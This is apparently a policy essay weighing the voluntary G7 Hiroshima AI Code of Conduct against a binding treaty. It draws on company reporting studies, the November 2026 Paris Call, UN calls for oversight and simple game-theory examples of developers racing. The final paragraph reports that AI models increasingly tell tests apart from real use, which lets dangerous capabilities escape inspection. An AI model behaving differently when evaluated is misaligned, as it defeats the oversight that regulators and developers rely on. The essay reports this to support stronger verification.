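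Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Hardly any company in the sample mentioned the danger of firms racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, though experts in a companion survey had ranked it among the most severe risks.

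These figures are based on what companies say in public, so they may understate or overstate what a firm does to manage a risk. The sample also leaves out companies that were not listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers for which the Code matters most.

Saeri and colleagues call the Hiroshima framework an initial but "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" attempt at standard reporting. They want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one. Companies would find it harder to respond with a general description of a risk department, but someone else would still have to check their answers.

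### What companies would have done anyway

None of this research can show what companies would have done without a code. The studies of the Hiroshima reports cover practices described after the G7 published the Code and have no earlier measurements for comparison. Some of those practices are older than the Code. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before the Hiroshima summit, so the system cards in its 2025 report continue an earlier practice.

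The White House study has a similar problem. Its automated searches looked for company actions since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies made their commitments that July. A company could therefore earn points for something it had done before making its commitments.

Comparing companies that report with those that don't would not show whether reporting improves their practices either. Companies with good practices have more to show and less to fear from publishing, so reporters would probably look better even if the form had no effect. Reporting companies also face other pressures. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies in the first round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If such a company tests its models more thoroughly, the reason may be the Code, the EU's law, a demanding customer or fear of a scandal, and its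 report can't show how much each contributed.

A better study would follow the same companies over time and compare them with similar ones that never reported. It could start with the 16 organisations that have filed twice, but their two reports are hard to compare because the OECD replaced many of the essay questions with checkboxes in between. A practice that first appears in 2026 may be new, or the company may not have mentioned it before. The reports due in 2027 could allow the first reliable year-to-year comparison, provided the OECD keeps the questions the same.

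## The case for voluntary codes over a treaty, and the objections

Company reports can't yet show whether the Code changes what developers do, so the choice between a voluntary code and a treaty still rests mostly on argument. The general case for soft law is much older than AI. States can agree on soft law more easily than on a treaty, and they give up less sovereignty by accepting it. It also leaves room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop, and makes it easier for governments, companies and campaigners with different aims to compromise.

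A treaty takes more trouble to make than a voluntary code, but breaking it is more damaging to a state. Guzman (2003) describes three ways for states to make breaking an agreement more damaging: they can make it a formal treaty, require disputes to go to a set procedure, or monitor what the parties do. States can choose any of these without the others, so a voluntary scheme can include inspections even though some treaties don't. People who argue about AI often treat the three as a package.

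### Who wants what

The main treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The newest voluntary text is the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Most of the major actors do not clearly favour either a treaty or voluntary codes.

| | Council of Europe convention, October 2026 | Paris Call, 10 November 2026 | Other evidence of its position |
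|---|---|---|---|
| United States | signed, not ratified | took part, did not sign | agreement with executives, mainly on self-regulation |
| Japan | signed, not ratified | signed | began the Hiroshima process |
| European Union | signed and ratified | not a signatory, but France, Finland and the Netherlands are | binding AI Act |
| China | not signed | not signed | binding domestic rules on generative AI since 2023 |

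The US signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden. The current US government seems to favor voluntary rules most when it arranges them itself. President Trump brought executives together this September to sign the self-regulation agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but the US was not among the signatories.

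The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue for the Code in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so compatible rules there would spare them from proving the same thing several times. The two scholars find that the G7 members' own rules already fit the Code well. But they don't present the Code as a substitute for law. They concede that soft law cannot guarantee compliance, and they want the G7 to add ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

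On the other side, CAIDP campaigns for governments to ratify the Council of Europe convention and apply it fully to private companies, though it also belongs to the Hiroshima process's Partners' Community. The European Parliament backed the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

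### The Paris Call and the UN's request

Two government websites give different lists of Paris Call signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the Canadian version's list of areas that need urgent results.

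Developers that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training. These promises are more concrete than most of the Code. Their promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could probably keep its current practices. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country without such standards.

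*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign it.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), reported from a summit in Barbados. He suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

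Guterres didn't use the word "treaty" in the reported remarks. The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. In the same speech, covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Since he was willing to ask for binding law on weapons, his use of the looser word "framework" for the most advanced AI seems deliberate. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, and his successor will inherit the deadline.

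### Speed

The G7 went from a summit instruction to a finished Code in a little over five months. The Council of Europe's drafting committee took over the convention in 2022, after earlier work on whether a treaty was feasible. Governments adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. In late October 2026, more than two years after the first signatures, the treaty still did not bind anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories by then but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

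This is a real advantage for the Code, but the comparison exaggerates it. The five months covered only the writing of the Code, and the reporting form came much later. Treaties can also be quick if governments are frightened enough. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months, and it took effect a month later. That convention was narrow, with one main duty, to warn other countries promptly. A duty to report serious AI incidents might be similarly narrow, and Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about incidents and near misses. The Council of Europe convention may therefore have been slow as much because it was broad and governments felt little urgency as because it was a treaty.

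### Ease of revision

AI changes faster than diplomats can renegotiate a treaty, whereas the OECD could add its questions on agents without asking any parliament.

But the G7 has not revised the Code itself, which suggests that an easy procedure doesn't make governments use it. Treaties can also allow quick changes. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers. A two-thirds vote is enough if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every party without new ratification. An AI treaty could set out the basic duties in its main text and put technical thresholds in an annex that the parties could amend in the same way.

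Defenders of easy revision rarely mention that governments can weaken a voluntary text as quickly as they can strengthen it, and that companies can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive. A developer deciding whether to spend heavily on safety would like to know that its competitors will face the same expectations in three years.

### Wider participation

A voluntary code needs no vote in the US Senate, and companies can sign up to it directly. It can also attract governments that would reject binding duties. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the non-binding statement from the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

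The Hiroshima framework makes limited use of this advantage, because its eligibility rules shut out developers based in China. Removing this barrier would take only a rule change, whereas a treaty needs each state's consent. Yet some of the scheme's supporters see the restriction as a strength. Habuka and Socol de la Osa value the G7 because it is a group of democracies, unlike the UN or the AI Safety Summits, and can therefore build human rights into its rules. That is a reasonable aim, but excluding Chinese developers makes the Code a poor tool for the risks on its list that cross borders most easily, such as biological weapons and offensive hacking.

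The Council of Europe convention also lacks China, which took no part in negotiating it and can join only by invitation once it is in force. The convention also binds companies less than its status as a treaty suggests. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations through its AI Act, so the treaty gives European companies few new duties.

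### Learning before legislating

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. A voluntary code looks like a way out, because companies can try different practices and lawmakers can later require the ones that work.

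Climate reporting has followed roughly this path. Saeri and colleagues recount that companies first published emissions in inconsistent formats, and in 2017 a task force recommended a common format. That gave regulators a shared vocabulary to build on, and mandatory standards followed.

In AI the order is partly reversed. The EU passed its AI Act almost two years before the OECD launched version 2.0, and companies can now reuse their legal paperwork to answer the voluntary questions. In June 2026 CeSIA compared these questions with the EU rules and found that four fifths concern matters that the Act or its accompanying code of practice covers (Ségerie and Salter, 2026, *Bridging frameworks*). Of these, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. That is a little under half of all the questions.

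The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework and the EU AI Act cover overlapping subjects, but the Act has much more force. The OECD asks developers which tests they use, while the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to regulators. The EU can fine those that don't comply up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, much of what companies give the regulators stays confidential. Anyone can read a Hiroshima report, so the framework can add something even where binding law exists.

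Legislators can also learn only so much from the reports, which contain few numbers and which the OECD doesn't verify. Reading all 35 from 2026 would show them which practices are popular, but not which ones prevent harm. A trial period also needs an end, and if governments never decide what evidence would lead them to legislate, "learning first" becomes hard to tell apart from not legislating.

### When a promise is enough

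None of these four arguments addresses the main doubt about voluntary rules, which is whether a company will keep a promise that costs it money. A small example shows when it might. Two developers each choose to be careful or to race, and the numbers measure how well each does.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

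If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for B. Signing a code doesn't change these payoffs, so both still race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful.

Now suppose that racing brings a penalty. If the penalty is certain and greater than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the other developer does. But the penalty applies only if somebody detects the racing. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of 5 becomes an expected penalty of only 0.5, so racing is still the better choice. With a 60% chance, a penalty of 2 becomes an expected penalty of 1.2, which is enough to deter racing. In this example, the milder penalty is more effective because detection is more likely.

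The developers might also stay careful without an outside penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other races, and then races from then on. A developer that races first gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Staying careful is therefore the better choice if a developer values each round more than a third as much as the one before it. This is the best theoretical argument for soft law between a few large companies that watch each other closely. It fails if they can't see what their rivals are doing, or if one of them expects to win so large a lead that later rounds won't matter. Some people at the leading labs talk about AI in those terms.

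Choosing a technical standard for labelling AI-generated images is a different game. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both use the same standard and 0 if they use different ones. Neither gains by departing from a standard the other has adopted, so they only need a way to agree on one, not a penalty. Soft law is well suited to such tasks, and the Hiroshima process includes several, such as common reporting formats and watermarking standards. Delaying a profitable model for another month of testing is much closer to the first game.

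The public debate about slowing down AI has the same structure, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

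### What could make racing costly

Voluntary codes mostly rely on reputational damage as a penalty, and the chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. US manufacturers launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for failing to do so. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were improving more slowly. As with the Hiroshima reports, good and bad performers could get the same recognition for taking part. The trade association later made outside certification compulsory for members, which is roughly what critics now want for AI.

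The comparison is imperfect because the public knows OpenAI and Google far better than it knows most chemical manufacturers, so a scandal could hurt them more. But a company that cuts corners and is lucky enough to avoid a visible accident faces no scandal.

Governments could impose a firmer penalty through their purchasing. A ministry could refuse to buy AI from any developer that hasn't filed a Hiroshima report, which would probably raise the number of reports quickly. To change how developers behave, the ministry would also have to require evidence, such as an outside audit. This works best on companies that want government contracts, since a developer with enough private customers could decline.

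Companies could be held liable for false statements in their reports. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes for transferring personal data from Europe, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it publicly. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But such liability would not stop a company from racing while describing its practices truthfully, and it would give companies a reason to make their answers vaguer.

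Mandatory reporting goes further than voluntary reporting because companies can't opt out by staying silent. A 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This is encouraging because the rule set no limit on emissions. But tonnes of carbon dioxide are much easier to compare than the quality of red-teaming exercises, so an AI law that only made the present questionnaire compulsory would probably achieve less. A country could pass a better law than that without waiting for a treaty.

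A treaty would matter most where national laws fall short because each government fears that strict rules at home will hand the lead to another country. States then face the same dilemma as two competing developers, and signing a treaty doesn't solve it by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. States also hesitate to punish each other because trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them too.

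An AI treaty would need a way to check what developers do, which is technically difficult and politically awkward. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even an inspector with full access could miss a dangerous capability. Better tests would help both a treaty body and a voluntary scheme, so governments can fund them now, whichever they eventually choose.
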